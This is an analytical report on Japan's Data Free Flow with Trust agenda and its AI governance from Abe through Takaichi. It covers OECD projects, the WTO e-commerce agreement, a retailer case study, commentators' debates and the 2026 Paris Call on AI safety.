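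The choice of the OECD also left out China, India, Indonesia and South Africa, which were not members. The last three were the G20 members that had refused the Osaka Track. Japan has tried to make up for this through ASEAN, whose digital ministers approved a Japanese package of data governance projects in January 2025. When Japan reported progress a year later, Indonesia expressed support for work on cross-border data flows, according to the Digital Agency.

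### What the experts have produced

The concept paper proposed four initial projects: making national transfer rules easier to find and understand, addressing data problems in sectors such as payments, collecting examples of privacy-enhancing technologies, and promoting the OECD's declaration on government access. By March 2026, the Digital Agency's project list had the first three and a newer one on health data, but not the promotion of the declaration. The agency expected to add a project on supply-chain data.

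A bank that sends money abroad also has to send data about the customer, and national rules on that data can conflict. The Expert Community's payments project is to find such barriers and recommend remedies. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, has a separate forum on the same problem. It first met in Basel in May 2025, with the OECD and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards on money laundering (FSB, *Forum on Cross-Border Payments Data convenes for the first time*, 2025). That forum promotes the FSB's own recommendations, so its work does not count as output of the Expert Community.

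*Legal transparency.* The G7 had suggested an international repository of transfer rules. The closest so far is a prototype, built under the Japan–ASEAN package, that gathers the laws and guidelines of ASEAN countries. Japan has interviewed companies about it. The OECD project is also mapping regional efforts of this kind and looking for points on which national laws agree. Businesses consulted for the OECD's *Moving forward on data free flow with trust* asked for transparent and predictable transfer rules.

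*Privacy-enhancing technologies* let organisations use data without fully revealing it. With homomorphic encryption, for example, a computer can calculate on data without decrypting it. This project has the most results to show. Japan, Canada and the OECD held a third expert workshop in 2025, and the OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) describes two groups of uses: improving AI models while exposing as little input data as possible, and letting several parties build or share a model confidentially. The OECD had promised a paper on this subject in a note for an expert workshop, though it is unclear how much of the result came from the Expert Community. Clarisse Girot, who heads the OECD's work on data flows and privacy, told the December 2024 panel that the technologies were promising but often expensive, and that some could disrupt a company's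 business model.

This is rather little for two years' work. The Digital Agency's slides list aims and activities for each project but no finished report on payments or legal transparency. The agency is the IAP's most committed backer and was briefing company executives, so it had good reason to mention one.

DFFT has had more success as a phrase in official statements. The G7 leaders reaffirmed it in their June 2025 statement on AI in Kananaskis, Canada, and connected it with trustworthy AI. Kishida had made the same connection in 2023 but did not get it into the communiqué. Even South Africa stressed the importance of DFFT in a chair's statement when it hosted the G20's digital ministers in September 2025. A chair's statement does not commit the other members, and neither text required any country to change its laws.

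### A trade agreement without data flows

Binding rules on data flows existed before Abe's Davos speech. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which Japan and ten other countries agreed in 2018, contains three rules that later negotiators often copied. Governments must let data cross borders, may not require companies to use local servers, and may not demand a program's source code as a condition of market access. Each rule has exceptions. A WTO agreement could have extended such rules to many more countries.

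At Hiroshima the G7 leaders still hoped to conclude the WTO e-commerce talks by the end of 2023, with a "high standard and commercially meaningful" result. That year the United States, until then a leading supporter of all three rules, changed its position. Yasuo Tanabe of RIETI, a Japanese research institute, describes the new stance as defensive, with more emphasis on consumer protection and national security (Tanabe (2026), in *Japan Should Lead Making Desirable Rules for Digital Trade*). Kanth (2026), in *MC14*, reports that the Biden administration then got the provisions on data flows and source code removed from the draft. Kanth writes for a group that opposes the agreement, but the articles he lists from a later draft support his account. They range from electronic signatures and invoices to spam and cybersecurity, and none covers cross-border data flows or localisation.

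The negotiators settled that text in July 2024. In February 2025 a group of them asked the WTO to adopt it formally, but they did not get the required consent of all 166 members. On 28 March 2026, at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, 66 members (not the same 66 as the Friends Group) therefore decided to go ahead under interim arrangements. They account for about 70% of world trade (Junio 2026, *MC14 in Yaoundé*). The United States is not among them, which Kanth attributes partly to disagreement over the exceptions for security and personal data.

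The E-Commerce Agreement will take effect after 45 acceptances, and only for those who accept it. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives explains that even then, the WTO's dispute procedure will probably not apply, because the agreement remains outside the WTO's legal framework. Jane Kelsey, an emeritus law professor at the University of Auckland, told Kanth that the participants were passing off a private arrangement as a WTO instrument. India made much the same objection to the negotiations in 2019. The objection has more force now that the participants are proceeding without the consensus they sought.

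Two days after the 66 made their announcement, the WTO's ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions lapsed. Members had renewed it periodically since 1998, but at Yaoundé they failed to agree. The United States wanted a permanent ban, while Brazil preferred a temporary one and wanted progress on agriculture in return. India, long the best-known opponent, indicated on 27 March that it could accept two more years in exchange for concessions elsewhere. Most members supported a five-year compromise draft, but Brazil and Turkey opposed it, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. The conference referred the question to the WTO's General Council in Geneva.

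The lapse leaves governments free to introduce tariffs, unless they have promised otherwise in another agreement. Parties to the E-Commerce Agreement will make that promise to each other. The lapse is still a setback for Japan, which joined the rest of the G7 in 2023 in calling for a permanent ban among all WTO members.

### One firm's customer data

Under Japanese privacy law, a firm generally needs its customers' consent to give their data to a company abroad, unless Japan recognises the destination's privacy protection as equivalent to its own. Japan has recognised the EU in this way since January 2019, so a retailer in Osaka can send its Japanese customers' records to an analytics company in Germany for processing without that consent.

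The EU–Japan data-flow provisions help keep this route open. They became part of the existing EU–Japan trade agreement in 2024, and they bar either side from, for instance, requiring companies to store or process data on its territory, with exceptions for privacy and other public policy aims. If Japan ordered retailers to keep all customer records in Japan, the EU could challenge the order under the trade agreement. Retailers could not bring the case themselves, because the obligations are between governments.

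The E-Commerce Agreement would add little because it has no rule on whether a government may stop the records from leaving, which is the issue that matters here. If Japan and the EU both accept the agreement and it takes effect, the retailer would benefit from common rules on such things as electronic contracts. Neither side could then charge customs duty on the transmission, though the retailer was probably never at risk of paying duty on its own customer list.

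The IAP gives the retailer no rights, but it could still save the retailer some trouble. The retailer might learn from the privacy-technology project how the German company could analyse the records without seeing customers' names. A guide to transfer rules would be less useful for Germany, where the law is well documented.

It would matter more if the retailer chose a company in Thailand. The EU–Japan provisions would not apply there, and Thailand is not in the CPTPP. Japan and Thailand both belong to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asian trade agreement, but its rules on data flows and local servers have broad exceptions for security and public policy. Tanabe points out that governments cannot take disputes over those exceptions to a panel. The retailer would depend mostly on Thai and Japanese privacy law and on its contract with the Thai company. The prototype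 would then be useful if it becomes a reliable guide to ASEAN countries' rules.

### Tanabe's case for APEC

Tanabe thinks Japan should now pursue rules through Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum that includes Japan, the United States, China and several ASEAN countries. He moderated an APEC workshop on digital trade in Shanghai in May 2026. He argues that, given the trouble at the WTO, Japan could use APEC to prepare provisions for a future Asia-Pacific free trade area and to mediate between governments with very different positions. For personal data he favours the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a scheme that began in APEC and certifies companies' privacy practices. *Realizing Data Free Flow with Trust* (Tan, 2025) similarly advises the G7 to build on regional agreements while global cooperation is weak.

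Tanabe also wants rules for industrial data. He thinks it should move more freely than personal data and that governments should define any security exceptions narrowly. He notes that firms often handle both kinds of data together, so privacy restrictions can also hold up industrial data. His position is close to what Abe proposed at Davos.

However, APEC members have the same disagreements. Tanabe himself says that China's position contrasts sharply with the CPTPP and that US policy swings between administrations. APEC's commitments are also voluntary. It would be a reasonable place to draft rules and find out who might accept them, but governments would still have to put those rules into a treaty before companies could rely on them.

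## How commentators judge continuity and change

Most commentators who compare Abe's agenda with Kishida's write about data and say little about AI. Japanese officials describe a single project that took four years to find an institution to host it. A 2024 study in *Frontiers in Sociology* argues instead that Japan gave up its original hope of a scheme China could accept. Some critics in developing countries object to the aim itself, so they think the change of forum matters little.

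### One project in stages

Kishida held the first view. Shortly before Japan took over the G7 presidency, he recalled that Japan had advocated DFFT in Davos and said it was now "taking the DFFT even further forward". *Operationalizing Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT)*, an early 2023 brief by Aidan Arasasingham and Matthew Goodman for the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes his remark. It describes DFFT as a concept that had spread through the G20, the G7 and bilateral trade deals, and that Japan now wanted to put into practice.

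Their brief also explains how Japan could change its method without changing its aim. DFFT, as they understand it, never required countries to have identical data laws. Governments would agree on common principles for privacy, security and intellectual property, then make their different laws work together through trade agreements or cooperation between regulators. Japan was already trying both, so on this reading the move from the WTO towards the OECD put more weight on one of these approaches. Japan also had an outside reason for the move, as the Biden administration was unlikely to support binding rules, partly because American unions feared they would limit Congress's freedom to regulate.

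Japan's trade-promotion agency, JETRO, funded the brief, but CSIS still complained that "trust" remained "vaguely defined" four years after Davos. This vagueness slightly weakens the case for continuity, because almost any data policy can count as carrying forward a vague idea.

Taro Kono, who was foreign minister in 2019 and digital minister in 2023, defends the same view from experience. In his essay *Data Free Flow with Trust*, he credits Abe with the concept and presents the partnership at the OECD (the IAP) as the way to make it work. He thinks a single global data regime is impossible, at least in the short term. He argues that governments need encryption and anonymisation as well as treaties, because the people who steal data adopt new technology quickly. Kono sees the value of DFFT in keeping this discussion going.

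He also writes that coordination was needed among "like-minded countries". The phrase describes the G7 in 2023 well, but in 2019 his own government sought and obtained the signatures of China and Russia.

The Digital Agency presents the history as a timeline with four entries, from the G20 in 2019 through two G7 plans to the IAP in 2023. The dates are correct, but the timeline omits the Osaka Track and the WTO, where progress stalled. The history looks continuous partly because of this omission.

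### A platform for Washington and Beijing

The case for change rests largely on statements by Keita Nishiyama, a former METI official. *Data Free Flow with Trust*, an article in *Frontiers in Sociology*, describes him as the concept's architect. He said Japan wanted to bridge the gap between the United States and the EU and, beyond that, to build a policy platform that both the United States and China could accept. "Trust" would be a standard of legitimacy that very different political systems could use.

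If he is right, the vagueness that CSIS criticised had a purpose, because a precise definition of trust that required independent courts or limits on state surveillance would have driven China away immediately.

The article argues that Japan soon abandoned this plan. Keidanren's business analyses had persuaded the government that China was worth pursuing as a digital trade partner. Then the pandemic began, tension between the United States and China rose, and Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Japan stopped seeking an approach both superpowers could accept and gave priority to the G7. In May 2022, Kishida told investors in London that authoritarian states were putting liberalism and democracy under pressure. By 2023, according to the article, DFFT had grown from a trade policy into an industrial, social and security policy that emphasised trust more than free flow.

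According to *How Fumio Kishida Shaped Japan's Foreign Policy* (2024), from the United States Institute of Peace, Kishida both continued Abe's wider foreign policy and departed from it. Abe had hoped to negotiate with Vladimir Putin over disputed islands, but in its national security strategy of December 2022, Kishida's government treated Russia as a serious security concern and called China's posture "the greatest strategic challenge".

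The article has less evidence for 2023. Its methods section dates the interviews to October to December 2021, and a footnote dates Nishiyama's to 18 November 2020. The interviewees could not have described decisions made later for the Hiroshima summit, so the article relies on speeches and published documents for that part of its argument. The two Kishida passages it quotes at length do not name DFFT. In one, from an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Kishida writes of the trust needed to uphold a free and open international order, and the article takes this to be the "trust" in DFFT. He may have meant that, but "trust" is a common word in diplomacy.

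Russia's invasion of Ukraine also came too late to have started the turn to the G7, though it may have confirmed it. The G7 had adopted its DFFT Roadmap in April 2021, ten months earlier.

Hideyuki Miura, a trade specialist at Kyorin University, also thought the 2019 plan had failed, but he did not regret losing China's participation. In *Japan's Role and Strategy in the Formation of Digital Trade Rules* (2023), he argued that DFFT had not become the core of a strong multilateral framework, partly because each country could interpret "trust" to suit itself. He wanted Japan to write strict rules for the Indo-Pacific that would restrain China.

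### "Window-dressing"

*Data Free Flow with Trust* reports that in 2019, the year of the Osaka summit, Singh and Vipra regarded "with trust" as "window-dressing" on a policy of free data flows that suited the companies already dominating the data market. On this view, the shift from the G20 to the G7 changed little, because the policy served the same interests in both.

Singh and Vipra's argument is about ownership more than privacy. A platform collects data from farmers, drivers or small shops in a developing country and sends it abroad, where it turns the data into profitable services. The country might later want a law giving those people or their communities a share of the value. Singh and Vipra argue that the country can never make such a law work if it has already promised to let data leave. DFFT's safeguards for privacy and security do not help, because a company can protect everyone's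 privacy perfectly and still keep all the profit.

The usual reply is that the "trust" in Data Free Flow with Trust was real. The *Frontiers* article cites Wang (2020) for the view that Japan brought to the G7 an emphasis on personal privacy that proved compatible with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. By 2018, Japanese legal scholars had wanted an alliance with Europe on privacy as a defence against large American technology companies and the state.

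This answers the charge of "window-dressing" fairly well, at least for trade between Japan and Europe. It does not show that DFFT produced the protection, since the EU recognised Japan's privacy rules as adequate on the same day Abe introduced the concept. It also does not address the complaint about ownership, because Singh and Vipra could accept everything Wang says about privacy and still ask who gets the money.

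Their warning applies best to trade agreements that ban data localisation, and poorly to the IAP and the WTO's E-Commerce Agreement, neither of which stops a government from restricting data. Governments have also continued to restrict data. The *Frontiers* article cites an OECD count of 92 localisation measures in 39 countries in 2021. Two-thirds of the measures required data to be stored locally and banned sending it abroad.

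Researchers could settle the economic argument only by comparing how local firms fared in similar developing countries that did and did not accept binding data-flow rules. CSIS notes that restrictions on data flows reduce a country's trade output, but total output does not show how the gains from lifting them are shared. The *Frontiers* article predicts that DFFT will reduce innovation and increase inequality, but it also lacks such a comparison.

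### Who is included

The case for change is strong on membership. China and Russia signed up at Osaka, but the later work took place in the G7 and the OECD, and they belong to neither.

Japan kept looking for partners outside the G7, though in separate arrangements with lighter commitments. Kishida invited India and Indonesia, two of the countries that had refused the Osaka Track, to the Hiroshima summit as guests, and Indonesia later backed the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan also remained a co-convenor of the WTO talks.

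Japan may have chosen to leave China out, but evidence of such a decision is missing. It may simply have taken the work to forums where it could get an agreement. Internal papers from METI and the foreign ministry for 2020 to 2022 could show which it did. If Japan tried to bring Beijing into the OECD projects, for example, the claim that it abandoned the common platform would need revising.

### How binding the rules are

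There is little room to dispute the continuity in AI policy, because both the G20's 2019 AI principles and the 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct are voluntary. Data policy changed more, since Abe wanted WTO rules on data flows and the new institution created under Kishida cannot make rules.

Kono would reply that the institution suits the problem better. Miura criticised the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore because so many of its commitments were to share good practice and begin discussions. He thought China, which had applied to join, could do so without much difficulty. He wrote before the G7 endorsed the IAP, but the same criticism would apply to it because it requires even less of governments.

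Japan still sought binding rules, and put them into agreements with the United States and Britain after Osaka and with the EU after Hiroshima. Its partners' reluctance, especially that of the United States, probably explains more of the softening than any change in Japan's own aims. Japan's negotiating record at the WTO in 2023 and 2024 would test this, because delegates with the same aims would have fought to keep the articles on data flows rather than give them up readily.

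### Osaka or ChatGPT

None of these commentators explains where the Hiroshima AI Process came from. The *Frontiers* article says only that people expected the summit to discuss generative AI, as the EU and China were preparing laws. CSIS previewed Japan's G7 plans for data that spring without mentioning AI. This suggests that the two agendas were still fairly separate, though a preview about data might have left out AI anyway.

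The Hiroshima Code and the 2019 principles share an OECD source, which is enough to explain their resemblance, but the Code's new material, such as testing for weapons risks, responds to what recent models could do. It seems likely that the G7 acted in 2023 because of generative AI, and that Japan's officials were ready to lead partly because of the country's earlier work. The best check would be Japan's draft plans for its G7 presidency from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If they proposed guidance on advanced AI, that would be evidence of the older agenda's influence.

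### Abe or the ministries

Kono says Abe "first articulated" DFFT, while the Digital Agency's timeline says "Japan proposed" it, without naming him. The *Frontiers* article traces the concept to the domestic arguments over Society 5.0. It also describes the 2019 plan as a reset of an approach Abe had tried at APEC in 2015, where protection of personal data had little chance of winning enough support. So Abe's policy had already changed once before Kishida inherited it.

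Early drafts of the Davos speech would help in judging how much of the continuity is due to Abe, particularly if they showed who limited DFFT to non-personal data and who placed it under the WTO. If ministries developed the idea, its survival through two changes of prime minister is unsurprising and is weaker evidence of Abe's personal legacy.

### AI policy under Takaichi

In May 2025 Japan enacted its first AI law, whose full title refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI, and that December it adopted an AI Basic Plan under the law. Within about six months the government had drafted a revision of the plan that takes account of cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (2026). The draft calls for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, and support for tools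 that detect AI-generated content.

Sanae Takaichi announced the draft of the second plan on 10 July 2026, in a statement published by the Prime Minister's Office. Much of the statement concerned investment in AI for particular industries and in "physical AI", such as robots. She also promised to review the AI law and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, and to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute. Under the Hiroshima Code, developers arrange the testing of their own models. A state power to evaluate them would go beyond anything Japan proposed in 2019 or 2023, although she did not say whether companies would have to cooperate.

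Her vocabulary had shifted as well. She used the phrase "trustworthy AI" four times that day and did not use "human-centred" at all.

Takaichi presents herself as Abe's heir mainly through his Free and Open Indo-Pacific strategy, which concerned sea lanes, the rule of law and regional connections. In Hanoi on 2 May 2026 she set out an updated version that included economic infrastructure for an age of AI and data. Boston Global Forum's *Shinzo Abe's FOIP Enters the AI and Data Age* (2026) calls this "a natural evolution" of Abe's vision. The forum runs a Shinzo Abe Initiative and used the speech to promote its own proposals, so its enthusiasm is not strong evidence of continuity. It mentions neither DFFT nor the Hiroshima process in its account.

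Yuichi Hosoya of Keio University is more cautious in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Why Takaichi Can't Be the Next Shinzo Abe* (2026). He points out that Takaichi brought back officials who had shaped Abe's diplomacy, but he thinks continuity is "necessary but not sufficient" because the region has become more dangerous and American policy less predictable. He is writing about foreign policy in general, but his argument fits AI reasonably well, since the security risks that now occupy Takaichi hardly featured in Abe's speeches on data.

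### Did Japan sign the Paris Call?

On 9 November 2026, Takaichi joined an online session of a meeting on AI security hosted by France. She described cyberattacks and loss of control of AI as new dangers and said international cooperation was essential. She also repeated that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon (Jiji Press, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026).

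The meeting's declaration, published in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), names the Hiroshima process first among the efforts that laid its groundwork. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and better sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut their models down. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and reports that the French safety centre CeSIA said it was too weak.

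Two days later Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Takaichi had called for more AI safety but had not signed. The claim that she had not signed is probably wrong. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and omits Japan, but according to a note beside the list, the declaration was open to new endorsements and the list was being updated. The next morning the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone.

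The Dutch version also matches the French host's wording where the Canadian version differs, which suggests that the Dutch text is later. But the Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list, so a clerical mistake is conceivable. Confirmation from Tokyo would remove the doubt.

If the Dutch list is right, Japan joined a declaration that only four of the seven G7 countries had signed. The United States and China had not signed it.

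Later that month, another Jiji report, *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), showed a more national side of the government's AI policy. It describes an outline of revised security documents due by the end of the year. Japan would aim to become the leading AI nation after the United States and China, reduce its reliance on others for AI and acquire technology that makes it indispensable to them. According to the *Frontiers* article, Japan had chosen between 2016 and 2018 to grow by tying its economy to American technology companies. Reducing reliance on foreign AI could make it more tempting for Japan to keep its data at home, though it does not require Japan to do so.
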